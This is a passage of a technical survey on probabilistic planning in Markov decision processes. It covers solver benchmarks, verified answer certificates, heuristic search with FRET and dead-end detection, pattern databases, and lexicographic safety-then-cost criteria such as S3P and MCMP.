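Hartmanns and colleagues first compared the algorithms in a 2023 conference paper. They rewrote the study and repeated the experiments for a journal version published in March 2026, partly because none of the 2023 test models contained traps that mattered. The new test set has 80 problems, 35 about reachability and 45 about expected rewards. Twelve of the 80 come from a collection built around end components. Each run was limited to four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes. An answer counted as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1% of the correct value, which was known for 71 of the problems.

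| Method | Solved | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, usual stopping rule (Storm) | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Value iteration, usual stopping rule (mcsta) | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Interval iteration (Storm) | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration (Storm) | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Linear programming, Gurobi solver (Storm) | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear programming, exact SoPlex solver (Storm) | 10 | 0 | 70 |
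| Policy iteration, exact, one component at a time (Storm) | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Rational search, an exact form of value iteration (Storm) | 25 | 0 | 55 |

The usual stopping rule was the fastest method, but it gave wrong answers on 6% of the problems in one tool and 9% in the other. Interval and optimistic value iteration made no errors in Storm and solved more problems than the usual rule. Neither was consistently faster than the other. Sound value iteration also made no errors in Storm.

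The number of problems that exact policy iteration solves depends heavily on the order of work. A planner can split a model into groups of states that can all reach one another and solve the groups nearest the end first, so that each group can use values already computed. Exact policy iteration solved 27 problems without this ordering and up to 50 with it. It solved still more when it started from a policy produced by value iteration. The study found no single best method, but value iteration was faster overall than linear programming, despite having worse theoretical limits.

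The ranking reverses on other models. On 200 problems from a system that monitors risk during operation, value iteration was often wrong, and policy iteration and linear programming did better. In those models, the agent often returns to the start, as it does in the two corridors.

Methods that are exact in theory also failed on the corridors. Storm's policy iteration in ordinary arithmetic was correct to within 0.01 only up to n = 20. Each of the nine linear-programming solvers failed beyond some length between 18 and 34, and most of them returned about 0.5. These solvers accept violations of the inequalities up to a tolerance that the user can set. Tightening it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ moved the failure point of two solvers from n = 18 to n = 28, but every setting failed at some length. Storm's exact engine remained correct, though it took longer. The sound forms of value iteration also gave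 correct answers, but they took too long for larger n.

An implementation of a sound algorithm can still give wrong answers. In mcsta, optimistic value iteration gave 2 wrong answers, interval iteration gave 12, and sound value iteration gave 13. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute at least some of these to bugs in the code that collapses end components.

### Rounding errors and checkable answers

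Most of these programs use floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits. Rounding to the nearest floating-point number can push a lower bound slightly above the true value or an upper bound slightly below it. A planner can prevent this with safe rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The bounds then stay valid, but they may stop moving before they meet, because rounding can erase improvements smaller than the last stored digit. The convergence proof for the formally verified implementation therefore assumes arithmetic of unlimited precision and does not cover floating-point numbers.

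Verifying a whole solver is a lot of work, and any change to the code requires new proofs. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) instead have the solver output a certificate with each answer. A much simpler program can check the certificate without trusting the solver.

For an upper bound, the certificate is a list of values that satisfies the condition from optimistic value iteration that one sweep raises none of them. For a lower bound, a sweep must lower no value, but this condition alone is too weak because giving every state the value 1 satisfies it. The certificate therefore also gives each state a number that bounds its distance from the goal, counting only actions whose average next value is at least the state's own value. Every non-goal state with a positive value must have a finite distance.

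Suppose someone claims a lower bound of 1 for the wait-or-go state. Waiting is the only action that meets the condition, and it never gets closer to the goal, so the distance is infinite and the checker rejects the claim. If the claimed bound is 0.9, going also meets the condition and may reach the goal in one move, so the checker accepts the claim.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that valid certificates imply correct bounds, and they generated a checker from the proof that uses exact fractions. They then ran Storm on 447 benchmark problems, asking for bounds within a relative difference of 0.000001. Exact policy iteration or an adapted form of interval iteration solved and certified 396 of them, about 89%. (The two groups of problems they list, 366 and 71, add up to 437, so one of the paper's counts is off.)

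Plain interval iteration with ordinary rounding often produced invalid certificates, because rounding broke the condition at some states. Safe rounding and smoothing both helped. Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of the old value and the newly computed one, which makes successive values move steadily in one direction but slows convergence. The best variant of interval iteration combined safe rounding with smoothing that gave the old value a weight of 0.05.

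Producing certificates made interval iteration 1.5 to 4 times slower and usually at most doubled the running time of exact policy iteration. Models with up to 100,000 states typically needed less than a minute, while those with more than ten million usually ran out of time. The verified checker usually handled a million states within 30 seconds, much of which it spent reading the file. Its guarantee covers the model it receives, but Chatterjee and colleagues did not verify the step in which Storm builds that model from a high-level description, so a mistake there would produce a correct certificate for the wrong model.

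### What an error of 0.000001 means

A solver with a tolerance of 0.000001 can easily separate the three plans, because the careful and exhaustive plans differ by 0.0009. With a tolerance of 0.001, it could return the careful plan and still meet its guarantee. A fourth plan with a goal probability of 0.9999004 would be 0.0000004 better than the exhaustive one, which is one fewer failure in 2.5 million attempts. A MAXPROB agent should pick the fourth plan, but a solver with a tolerance of 0.000001 may return either of these two. Its choice can depend on details like the order in which it examines the actions.

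When success is almost certain, a small error in its computed probability can be as large as the probability of failure. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.999999 fails ten times as often as one that succeeds with probability 0.9999999, yet the two probabilities differ by only 0.0000009. To distinguish such policies, a planner can instead compute the minimum probability of failure, with a tolerance relative to that probability. A relative tolerance of 0.001 is enough to distinguish failure rates of one in a million and one in ten million.

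The guarantee may also cover only the value, not the policy. Suppose an agent can go, which leads to the goal or a dead end with equal probability, or stall, which leaves it where it is with probability 0.999999 and otherwise leads to the dead end. The true value is 0.5. An estimate of 0.500001 is within the tolerance, but it gives stalling a value of about 0.5000005, which is higher than the value of going. An agent that acts greedily on this estimate stalls until it reaches the dead end, so its goal probability is 0. Collapsing traps doesn't help, because the stalling loop can end at any step and so isn't a trap.

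Choosing greedy actions from the lower values solves this. Value iteration from 0 never lowers a value, so the greedy action's average next value is always at least the current one. In a model without traps, every run almost surely finishes, so the greedy policy reaches the goal with at least the probability given by the lower values. In the stalling example, any estimate below 0.5 makes going the better action. If the lower and upper bounds at the starting state are within 0.000001 of each other, this policy's goal probability is within 0.000001 of P*.

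A finite MDP has finitely many policies that fix one action per state, so there is a smallest nonzero difference between the best policy's probability of reaching the goal and the others'. Palasamudram and colleagues use this fact in a proof, where any such policy within the tolerance must be optimal once the tolerance is below that difference. But the difference is usually unknown in advance and can be far smaller than 0.000001. If the exact maximum is needed, the planner can use policy iteration with exact fractions, which compares policies without any tolerance.

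## Searching large planning problems without visiting every state

Most of the methods above need a complete list of states, which planning problems rarely provide. A planner usually receives a list of facts, such as "the truck is at the depot", and a list of actions. Each action has a precondition, which determines when the agent may take it, and one or more outcomes. Each outcome has a probability and makes certain facts true or false. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given time, so n facts can produce up to 2ⁿ states.

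*Pattern Databases for Goal-Probability Maximization in Probabilistic Planning* (Klößner, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021) uses a small delivery problem as an example. A truck has to carry a package from L1 to L2 over road R1, then to L3 over road R2. When the truck first tries a road, it gets through with probability 0.8; otherwise the road stays blocked. The package arrives only if both roads are clear, so the maximum probability of delivery, P*, is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The truck can be in three places, the package in four (counting the truck), and each road can be unknown, clear or blocked, which makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 states. With 20 such roads, the road conditions alone would have about 3.5 billion combinations.

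### Starting from an optimistic estimate

A planner that knows where the agent starts can often avoid most of the states by using heuristic search. A heuristic is a quick estimate of a state's value. For goal probability, the estimate must never be lower than P*, and planning researchers call such an estimate admissible. An estimate of 1 is always admissible. The search repeats two steps:

1. Follow the greedy policy from the starting state and look for states whose values an update would change.
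2. Update those states, which may change the greedy policy.

The search stops when it finds no more such states. States that the greedy policies never reach need no updates. If the problem has no traps, the final policy is optimal, because no alternative looks better even when the planner overestimates it.

The estimates save work only if they rate some actions worse than others. For example, the delivery robot's planner could discard the shortcut, which had at most a 0.8 chance of reaching the goal, without exploring the district behind it.

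Labeled real-time dynamic programming (LRTDP), by Bonet and Geffner, is a widely used search method. It simulates runs of the greedy policy and updates the values of the states they visit. Once the values of a state and of every state the greedy policy can reach from it have stopped changing, LRTDP labels the state as solved, and later runs stop when they reach it.

### FRET

Traps defeat this scheme, because a search that starts from optimistic values can settle on values that are too high. In 2011 Kolobov and colleagues introduced FRET (Find, Revise, Eliminate Traps), which alternates between searching and removing traps:

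1. Search until the values of the states that the greedy policy can reach stop changing.
2. Build the greedy graph. It contains every action that ties for best, in every state the agent can reach by taking such actions.
3. Look for traps in this graph, which are groups of non-goal states that the agent cannot leave by greedy actions.
4. If no action of any kind leads out of a trap, set the values of its states to 0. Otherwise, lower them to the value of the best exit.
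5. Return to step 1, and stop when step 4 changes nothing.

On the two loading bays, where the robot can take a ramp that works with probability 0.9 or a lift that works with probability 0.7, FRET takes three rounds. Suppose every value starts at 1, including that of the dead end. In the first round, all actions tie, so the ramp and the lift count as ways out of the bays. The only trap is the dead end, so FRET lowers its value to 0. In the second round, the ramp has a value of 0.9 and the lift 0.7, while driving between the bays still has an estimated value of 1. Only the drives are greedy, so the bays form a trap, and FRET lowers both of their values to 0.9. In the third round, the ramp ties with driving and leads out of the bays, so FRET changes nothing and stops with the correct value of 0.9.

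The greedy graph can be very large. When most values are still 1, almost every action ties for best, and the graph contains nearly every state that the agent could reach. In 2016, Steinmetz and colleagues therefore changed step 2 to build the graph from only one greedy action per state, the one that the current policy takes.

The variant still finds an optimal policy. If the current policy has no traps, its runs almost surely end, so the equations for its values have only one solution, the policy's true goal probabilities. These values are also upper bounds on P*, so no policy can do better.

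Each round removes fewer traps on the smaller graph, which can make the search slower. In NoMystery, a delivery problem on an uncertain road map, the original FRET needed 11 rounds on average and the variant more than 20,000. The variant visited about 430,000 states instead of 2.6 million, but took more than four times as long.

### Detecting dead ends

Planners that minimize cost can choose from many good estimates of the remaining cost. For a long time, planners that maximize the probability of reaching the goal had few estimates besides one that assigns 0 to states they could prove were dead ends and 1 to all others.

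The usual way to prove that a state is a dead end ignores the probabilities. The planner replaces each action with several deterministic ones, one for each possible outcome. In this version of the problem, called the all-outcomes determinization, the agent can choose the outcome of each action. If it still can't reach the goal, the state is a dead end. If it can, this proves only that P* is above 0, so the estimate remains 1. In the delivery problem, the determinization shows that the truck cannot succeed once R1 is blocked. But it gives the starting state the value 1 instead of 0.64, because the agent can choose the outcomes in which both roads are clear.

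Solving the determinization at every state would take too long, so planners use quick tests that may miss a dead end but never label a state a dead end when it isn't one. SixthSense, the detector that Kolobov and colleagues used, learns rules for recognising dead ends from a few features of a state. Other tests come from classical planning, where each action has a single known outcome. Many cost estimates from that field return infinity only when no plan exists.

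Limited budgets make these estimates more useful. If the agent has 5 units of fuel left and even the luckiest route needs at least 6, the state is a dead end. A limited budget also removes traps when every action uses some of it, because the remaining budget is part of the state and no state can recur once the budget has fallen. FRET is then unnecessary, and value iteration can compute P* in a single backward pass that updates every state once.

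### Merging equivalent states

Many states differ only in details that no longer matter. Suppose two one-way roads lead out of L1 and the truck leaves by the second. After that, it can never use the first road, so two states that differ only in whether that road is blocked have the same future.

A bisimulation groups together states that behave alike. Any two states in a group must allow the same actions, and each action must have the same probability of leading from either state into any given group. The planner can then solve a smaller MDP whose states are the groups, and its solution is optimal for the original problem.

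Grouping states saves little if the planner must first build the whole state space, so Steinmetz and colleagues use merge-and-shrink, a technique from classical planning. It starts with a separate small model for each state variable, such as the truck's position, and combines the models two at a time, grouping equivalent states after each combination. They apply it to the all-outcomes determinization, so two states can be grouped only if each outcome leads from both to the same group. This condition is stricter than necessary, because only the total probability of reaching each group has to match. The planner may miss some groupings, but those it finds are valid.

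### Settling for less than the maximum

Often the exact maximum isn't needed. Steinmetz and colleagues define two easier tasks:

- AtLeastProb asks for a policy with a goal probability of at least θ, or a proof that none exists.
- ApproxProb asks for a policy whose goal probability is within δ of the maximum.

In penetration testing, a company may want to know whether an attacker can reach its customer data with a probability above 0.01, and would gain little from knowing the exact maximum probability.

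A planner that has lower and upper bounds on P* at the starting state can stop early. For AtLeastProb, it returns a policy as soon as the lower bound reaches θ, or "impossible" as soon as the upper bound falls below θ. For ApproxProb, it stops when the gap between the bounds is at most δ. Under MAXPROB, the lower bound allows an early stop only if it reaches 1. With θ = 0.99, all three plans in the opening comparison are acceptable, so the planner may return the cheap plan if it finds that one first. A MAXPROB planner must keep searching until it finds the exhaustive plan.

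Thresholds far from P* were usually easier to settle than those close to it. Penetration testing was an exception at low thresholds. Its goal probabilities are typically small, so a search could quickly prove that 0.2 could not be reached but took a long time to do the same for 0.1.

Finding a good policy and proving it optimal call for different kinds of search. Steinmetz and colleagues compared LRTDP with a depth-first search that kept only a lower bound. They looked at problems without cycles that both algorithms solved and that took at least one of them a second or more. The depth-first search found an optimal policy sooner in 56% of these cases. But unless its lower bound reached 1, it had to explore every remaining state to prove the policy optimal. LRTDP's upper bound often made that unnecessary.

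### What each technique contributed

In the 2011 experiment, FRET solved six of the 15 Exploding Blocksworld problems from the 2008 competition and value iteration solved four, but only FRET had a dead-end detector. When Steinmetz and colleagues gave value iteration a detector, it also solved six, so the 2011 result does not show how much of FRET's advantage came from searching and how much from detecting dead ends.

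Their own experiments used 1,089 problems, drawn from planning competitions, tasks with limited fuel, energy or money, and simulated penetration tests. Each planner had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem. The table shows how many MAXPROB problems each of the selected methods solved.

| Problems | Method | No dead-end detection | With dead-end detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 925 without cycles | Value iteration | 546 | 658 |
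| 925 without cycles | LRTDP | 581 | 718 |
| 925 without cycles | Value iteration on merged states | 564 | not needed |
| 164 with cycles | Value iteration | 81 | 83 |
| 164 with cycles | LRTDP with the original FRET | 81 | 84 |
| 164 with cycles | LRTDP with the 2016 variant | 96 | 105 |
| 164 with cycles | Value iteration on merged states | 64 | not needed |

Dead-end detection helped more than search on the problems without cycles. LRTDP solved 137 more problems with it, 96 of them from the budget-limited versions of Exploding Blocksworld and three resource domains, NoMystery, Rovers and TPP. Search helped even when the starting estimate was 1 everywhere. Once the planner finds that one outcome of an action fails, the action's value falls, and the planner may never need to explore the other outcomes. When both planners used detection, search solved 60 more problems than value iteration,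 30 of them in Exploding Blocksworld and the Random domain.

Search mainly let the planner solve a wider range of problems. On problems small enough for value iteration, search usually visited fewer states but updated them many times, so it was often no faster.

On the problems with cycles, the original FRET barely improved on value iteration. The 2016 variant solved 21 more problems than the original when both used dead-end detection. The number solved rose from 6 to 14 in Exploding Blocksworld, by 4 each in Tireworld, Random and Rovers, and by 2 in TPP, but fell from 5 to 4 in NoMystery. In Tireworld, the variant visited about 500 states on average, while value iteration visited 1.2 million. The variant solved the most problems, 108, when combined with a depth-first search instead of LRTDP.

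Steinmetz and colleagues report gains of 9% from search alone, 12% from search with dead-end detection and 32% from the FRET variant. Calculated from the counts in the table, the gains are 8%, 11% and 25%, respectively. They also report that early stopping solved 8% more AtLeastProb problems at θ = 0.2 and 7% more at θ = 0.9.

On the problems with cycles, the planners stopped when no update changed a value by more than 0.00005, which can leave a large error even in problems counted as solved. On the problems without cycles, the values become exact after finitely many updates.

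Merging states helped in only a few domains, because working out which states to merge often took too long. It did best in TriangleTireworld, a driving problem on a triangular map where moves go in only one direction. Value iteration on the merged states solved maps with sides of up to 74, while the best earlier planner reached 70. That planner guarantees an optimal answer only when some policy is certain to succeed.

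### Estimates between 0 and 1

A detector cannot distinguish a state with goal probability 0.1 from one with 0.9. Klößner and colleagues improved on this with pattern databases, an idea from classical planning. The planner chooses a few of the problem's variables, called a pattern, and deletes the others from the preconditions, outcomes and goal. It solves this smaller MDP exactly and stores the goal probabilities in a table. During the search, it uses each state's table entry as the estimate of that state's goal probability.

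The entry is never lower than P*, because deleting variables can only remove obstacles. Adding a variable to the pattern never makes the estimate worse. The simplified model is still an MDP, because an action's outcome probabilities are the same in every state where the agent can take it. Other ways of simplifying a model may group states whose actions have different probabilities, so the result is no longer an MDP.

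In the delivery problem, the pattern of truck, package and R1 ignores whether R2 is blocked. With this pattern, the truck can retry R2 until it gets through, so only R1 can stop it, and the estimate for the starting state is 0.8. The pattern of truck, package and R2 also gives 0.8. Both estimates are closer to the true probability of 0.64 than the detector's estimate of 1, and their product is 0.64.

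Multiplying is not always safe, because the product can be lower than the true probability, and a search that used it might discard the best action. Suppose a coin toss sets two variables, v and w, both to 1 or both to 0, and the goal requires both to be 1. The patterns {v} and {w} each give 0.5, so the product is 0.25, but the true probability is 0.5. Klößner and colleagues prove that multiplying is safe if each action is random in at most one pattern. An action that either works or changes nothing doesn't count as random, because the agent can repeat it until it works. The coin toss fails this condition because it is random in both patterns, but trying R1 meets it because it is random only in the pattern that contains R1.

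In experiments, Klößner and colleagues found that pattern databases that ignored probabilities often outperformed earlier estimates, and that including the probabilities could bring significant further gains. The benefit depends on which variables the planner keeps. *Pattern Selection Strategies for Pattern Databases in Probabilistic Planning* (Klößner, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2022) examines how to choose them.

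### When success is certain

In 2012, Kolobov and colleagues compared two methods on 21 problems from Exploding Blocksworld and a domain called Drive. One first maximizes goal probability with FRET and then minimizes cost, while the other runs a single search that charges a fixed penalty for failure. The method with FRET was at least ten times slower on every problem. The gap was widest where the agent could be sure of reaching the goal from the starting state (P* = 1), though one might expect those problems to be the easiest.

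The cause is the starting estimate. If the agent can be sure of success from every state, P* is 1 everywhere, and 1 is the only estimate that is never too low. FRET therefore starts with the correct values but still has to check them. Since every action ties for best, the greedy graph contains every reachable state and every action available there. A better heuristic would not help, because even a perfect pattern database would return 1 for every state.

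The 2016 variant avoids building that graph because it checks only the states that one policy can reach. Without dead-end detection, it solved five Exploding Blocksworld problems, while the original solved four. In the largest of the five, the goal can be reached with certainty. But the values still don't show which actions lead towards the goal. A policy that picks arbitrarily among tied actions may cycle without reaching it, and the planner then has to remove these traps over successive rounds.

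Estimates of remaining cost can guide a search that minimizes cost, because they can differ from state to state even when every goal probability is 1. However, part of this search's speed comes from assuming that a proper policy exists. Kolobov and colleagues point out that standard cost-minimizing methods make this assumption, while a method that first computes P* proves it.

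## Safest first, then cheapest

MAXPROB does not distinguish between two policies that reach the goal with equal probability, even if one takes much longer. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Frozen Lake, a game in which a robot must cross a slippery grid to a target without falling into holes. When the robot tries to move right, it succeeds with probability 0.8 and slides up or down with probability 0.1 each. The model checker Storm returned a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching the target but takes 345 steps on average to get there. Another policy with the same probability takes 34 steps on average.

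The lexicographic criterion rules out this kind of waste. It ranks policies by goal probability and uses cost only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

### Whose cost counts

Unavoidable dead ends can make the average cost over all runs infinite, so the planner has to leave some costs out. The three main versions of the criterion differ in which costs they leave out.

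*Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) defines the S3P criterion. Among the policies with the highest goal probability, it selects the one whose successful runs have the lowest average cost. Kolobov and colleagues published the same idea that year as iSSPUDE, an SSP with unavoidable dead ends and an infinite penalty for entering one. They learned of S3P only after submitting their paper. S3P covers more problems because it also allows negative costs and zero-cost loops. When every action has a positive cost, the two criteria select the same policies.

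Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux proposed a third version in 2017, MCMP (minimum cost given maximum probability). It averages cost over all runs, but stops adding cost to a failed run once it enters a dead end. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes this as a "giving up" action that ends a run once the target is out of reach.

The choice of average can change the best policy. Suppose two routes both reach the goal with probability 0.9:

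| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a successful run | 10 | 9 |
| Cost of a failed run, up to the dead end | 1 | 20 |
| Average over successful runs (S3P, iSSPUDE) | 10 | 9 |
| Average over all runs (MCMP) | 9.1 | 10.1 |

S3P and iSSPUDE select route B, and MCMP selects route A. If the cost is fuel, MCMP's average is the fuel bill per attempt, including failed attempts. If the cost is time, the average over successful runs may be more useful. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel's *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* gives the example of a firefighting drone that crashes after ten seconds. Those ten seconds do nothing to put out the fire, so the operator cares only how often drones fail and how quickly the others arrive.

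They also warn that averaging cost over all runs can favour policies whose failures have low cost. That is why MCMP selects route A, whose failures come early. Because MCMP maximizes goal probability first, this bias can only affect the choice between policies that are equally likely to reach the goal. Without that priority, it can favour a policy that fails more often.

### Solving the problem in two stages

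Cost matters only among the safest policies, so a planner can settle goal probability first. Kolobov and colleagues derive a method for the average over successful runs:

1. Compute P* for every state.
2. Remove the dead ends, and in each remaining state keep only the actions that are greedy for P*, meaning that Σ P(s′ | s, a) · P*(s′) equals P*(s).
3. Replace the probability of each transition by P̂(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P*(s′) / P*(s).
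4. Minimize expected cost in the new model, which is an ordinary SSP.

Step 2 excludes no policy that maximizes the probability of reaching the goal, because taking a non-greedy action in any reachable state lowers that probability. Step 3 applies the rule for conditional probability. If the agent takes action a in s and acts optimally from then on, it moves to s′ and later succeeds with probability P(s′ | s, a) · P*(s′), and it succeeds at all with probability P*(s). Dividing the first probability by the second gives the probability that it moved to s′, given that the run succeeded. The new probabilities add up to 1 because step 2 kept only actions for which the products add up to P*(s).

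For the delivery robot, P* is 0.9 at Start and Track. The shortcut gives a success probability of only 0.78, so step 2 removes it. The new probabilities for driving on from Track are 0.45 × 1 / 0.9 = 0.5 for Base, 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.9 = 0.5 for Track, and 0 for the Ditch. These match the safer track from the first section, on which the robot almost surely arrives. Driving on takes two steps on average and the detour adds one, so a successful run has an average cost of 3.

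The new model has a proper policy because it contains no dead ends. If every action has a positive cost, a policy that never arrives has an infinite expected cost, so both assumptions of a standard SSP hold. The equation for the expected cost J of a non-goal state is then

J(s) = min (over kept actions a) [c(s, a) + Σ (over next states s′) P̂(s′ | s, a) · J(s′)],

where c(s, a) is the cost of the action and J is 0 at the goal.

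This also settles the earlier ties. In the wait-or-go state, step 2 keeps both actions, but once waiting has a cost, step 4 chooses going. Teichteil-Königsbuch's update equations, which are equivalent to step 4, likewise reject any policy that circles forever, because its cost grows without limit. He proves that an optimal policy exists for any costs, but claims convergence to it only when every action outside the goal has a positive cost, and says that the convergence proof was too long to print.

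Even if all costs are positive, discounting them can leave no cheapest policy among those most likely to reach the goal. Suppose going to the goal costs 1, waiting costs 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.8. Waiting once and then going costs 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, and each further wait lowers the total, which approaches 0.5. Waiting forever costs 0.5 but never reaches the goal, so for every policy that goes, a cheaper one goes later. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) also gives an MDP in which no policy is optimal for this combination of objectives.

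Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, working in model checking, reach a similar two-stage method. They prune the non-greedy actions and then optimize a modified objective, which takes two calls to a standard tool such as Storm. Their problem is to minimize the average length of successful runs among the safest policies. This is S3P with a cost of 1 per step, and planning researchers had published S3P eleven years earlier. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues write that earlier work on combining several objectives did not formally cover their problem.

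### MCMP as a flow of visits

For MCMP, steps 1 and 2 stay the same. The planner then keeps the original probabilities and treats a dead end as a place where the run stops at no further cost. Trevizan and colleagues also write the whole problem as a linear program. Its variables x(s, a) are the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Let out(s) be the sum of x(s, a) over all actions, and let in(s) be the expected number of arrivals in s, counting the start of the run as one arrival at the starting state. The program is:

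minimize Σ c(s, a) · x(s, a) over all states and actions, subject to

- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every non-goal state and action;
- out(s) ≤ in(s) for every non-goal state s;
- the expected arrivals at goal states add up to P* at the starting state.

In an ordinary SSP, out(s) equals in(s), because the agent must leave every non-goal state it enters. The inequality lets the agent stop. But it can't give up in a state from which it could still succeed, even to lower its cost, because there would then be too few arrivals at the goal. A planner can find P* at the starting state by solving a similar program that maximizes arrivals at the goal.

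In the solution, the robot on average takes the detour once and drives on twice. That gives 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 arrivals at Base and 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 arrivals in the Ditch, where the run ends. The total cost is still 3, because failed runs are on average as long as successful ones.

Linear programming did badly against value iteration in the benchmark comparison described earlier, partly because a standard solver needs every state written out. i-dual, which Trevizan and colleagues published in 2017, searches the linear program heuristically and adds states as it needs them. Roche and colleagues credit it with significant speedups over standard solvers.

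### An example where the cheapest policy almost always fails

Teichteil-Königsbuch illustrates the need for the criterion with a small MDP. The agent starts in a state I and can take four actions there:

- "Cheap try" costs 1 and "dear try" costs 2. Each leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to a halfway state with probability 0.1.
- "Cash in" costs −1, so it pays the agent. It leads to a dead end with probability 0.9 and to the halfway state with probability 0.1.
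- "Stay" leaves the agent in I.

The only action in the halfway state has cost 1 and leads to the goal or the dead end with equal probability. Staying in the dead end adds no cost.

| Policy | Goal probability | Average cost, all runs | Average cost, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap try | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Dear try | 0.95 | 2.1 | 2.05 |
| Cash in | 0.05 | −0.9 | 0 |

Minimizing cost alone selects cashing in, which fails 95% of the time. All three lexicographic criteria select the lower-cost try. The paper gives 1.85 for the higher-cost try's successful runs, but its formula, 1.95 / 0.95, gives 2.05.

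The result doesn't depend on the negative cost. If cashing in cost the agent 0.5, its average cost would be 0.6, still below 1.1. The important condition is that failing adds no cost. If the dead end cost 1 per step, all four policies would have infinite cost and plain minimization could not rank them, but the average over successful runs would not change.

His experiments illustrate the same point with a grid in which crossing a door can make the goal disappear. Two routes reach the goal with the same probability. The first costs less while the goal remains, but every move costs more after the goal disappears. Planners that minimized discounted cost over all runs took the second route because its failed runs cost less, but their successful runs cost much more. S3P took the first route. The experiments show how the criteria differ, but the largest problem had only 247 states, so they give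 little evidence of how well the method scales.

### Any cost for any gain

The lexicographic criterion fixes the choice between equally safe policies, but it leaves the main difficulty of MAXPROB in place. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, prove that there is no limit to what it will pay. For any amount L, however large, and any probability δ, however small, there is an MDP with two policies such that:

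- the safer policy's goal probability is higher by less than δ;
- the safer policy costs more by over L;
- the criterion selects the safer policy.

A single decision between two actions is enough for the proof. Action b costs 1 and reaches the goal with a probability above 1 − δ but below 1, and otherwise leads to a dead end. Action a reaches the goal for certain and costs more than L + 1. With δ = 0.000001 and L = 1 billion, an agent that chooses a accepts more than a billion in extra cost to remove a risk of less than one in a million. It doesn't matter which runs' costs the planner averages, because every run consists of a single action. S3P, iSSPUDE and MCMP all choose a.

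In their longer example, a person wants to cross a river that flows towards a waterfall. They can walk 10,000 meters upstream to a bridge, which is certain to be safe, or swim from any point on the way. The further upstream they start swimming, the less likely they are to drift over the falls. The criterion always selects the bridge. In a smaller version that Freire and Delgado used for experiments, the bridge route cost 201, and the criterion would select it whether the current pushed the swimmer downstream on 40% of strokes or on 80%. With the weaker current, swimming from halfway up the bank would cost about half as much and would end at the waterfall less than once in a billion attempts.

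The theorem proves that such cases exist but not that they are common. Roche and colleagues cite it for the claim that planners with this strict priority "often discard highly efficient policies for negligible safety gains", but it does not support "often". How often this happens depends on whether the model includes high-cost ways to remove small risks.

No two of the three plans from the first section have the same goal probability, so cost doesn't affect the choice, and the lexicographic criterion selects the exhaustive plan, as MAXPROB does. The exhaustive plan costs 9,900 more than the careful plan and raises the goal probability by 0.0009, which works out to 11 million per failure prevented. Moving from the cheap plan to the careful one costs 11,000 per failure prevented. The criterion selects the safer plan in both comparisons, and would do so whatever the extra cost.

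### What happens at a tie

If the careful plan were exactly as safe as the exhaustive one, with a goal probability of 0.9999, the planner would compare costs, choose the careful plan and save 9,900. If the careful plan's goal probability were lower by one part in a trillion, the planner would go back to the exhaustive plan. Near a tie, a tiny error in an estimated probability can therefore change which plan the agent chooses. Telling the two cases apart by experiment would take around 10²⁰ attempts.

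Some ties don't depend on precise numbers. On a stretch of ice without holes, a Frozen Lake robot that walks straight and one that wanders are equally likely to reach the goal, as long as both eventually leave by the same way. This holds even if the chance of slipping there changes, so the reduction from 345 steps to 34 is secure. But if two routes each happen to carry a 0.0001 risk for unrelated reasons, any correction to either number breaks the tie.

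Rounding causes a similar problem in step 2 of the two-stage method, which requires an exact equality. If the planner tests rounded numbers for exact equality, it may discard an optimal action and miss a much cheaper policy. If it accepts differences of up to 0.000001, it may keep actions that slightly lower the probability of reaching the goal. A policy that takes 1,000 such actions in a run, each lowering the probability by 0.0000005, loses about 0.0005 in total, which is about 500 times the tolerance.

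### When failure has no price

The usual defence of strict priority is that some failures, such as a death on Everest, have no acceptable price. Kolobov and colleagues use this example to motivate iSSPUDE. For someone who accepts this defence, the theorem of Freire and Delgado is no objection. If no sum of money compensates for a death, then it is correct to pay a billion to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, and any criterion that ruled this out would be wrong. With strict priority, the planner also doesn't have to put a price on a life.

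Freire and Delgado argue that an agent should accept a small increase in risk if it greatly reduces the cost. They therefore reject putting safety strictly before cost, at least as a description of what decision-makers want. People seem to make this trade when they drive to save time despite some risk of death.

The Everest example has a second weakness, even if a life has infinite value. The criterion maximizes the chance of reaching the summit and doesn't distinguish between ways of failing to reach it. A climber who stays safely at base camp has a goal probability of 0, the same as one who is certain to die on the way up. If the only route reached the summit with probability 0.01 and killed the climber otherwise, a climber following the lexicographic criterion would take it. Someone who put survival above everything else would minimize the probability of death first and stay at base camp.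 The defence therefore fits tasks in which missing the goal is itself the disaster, such as shutting down a failing reactor.

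## Trading success against cost

In most tasks failure has a cost, and an agent has to know how much extra cost a little more safety is worth. The goal alone doesn't specify this. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) defines a goal as a condition that an agent prefers to its opposite, all else being equal. In the paper's example, a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas prefers having them if nothing else changes, but it may prefer to go without if getting them takes too long or ends with a slip on a peel. The definition ranks only outcomes that are identical apart from the goal, so it doesn't rank the cheap, careful and exhaustive plans, which differ in cost as well as in goal probability.

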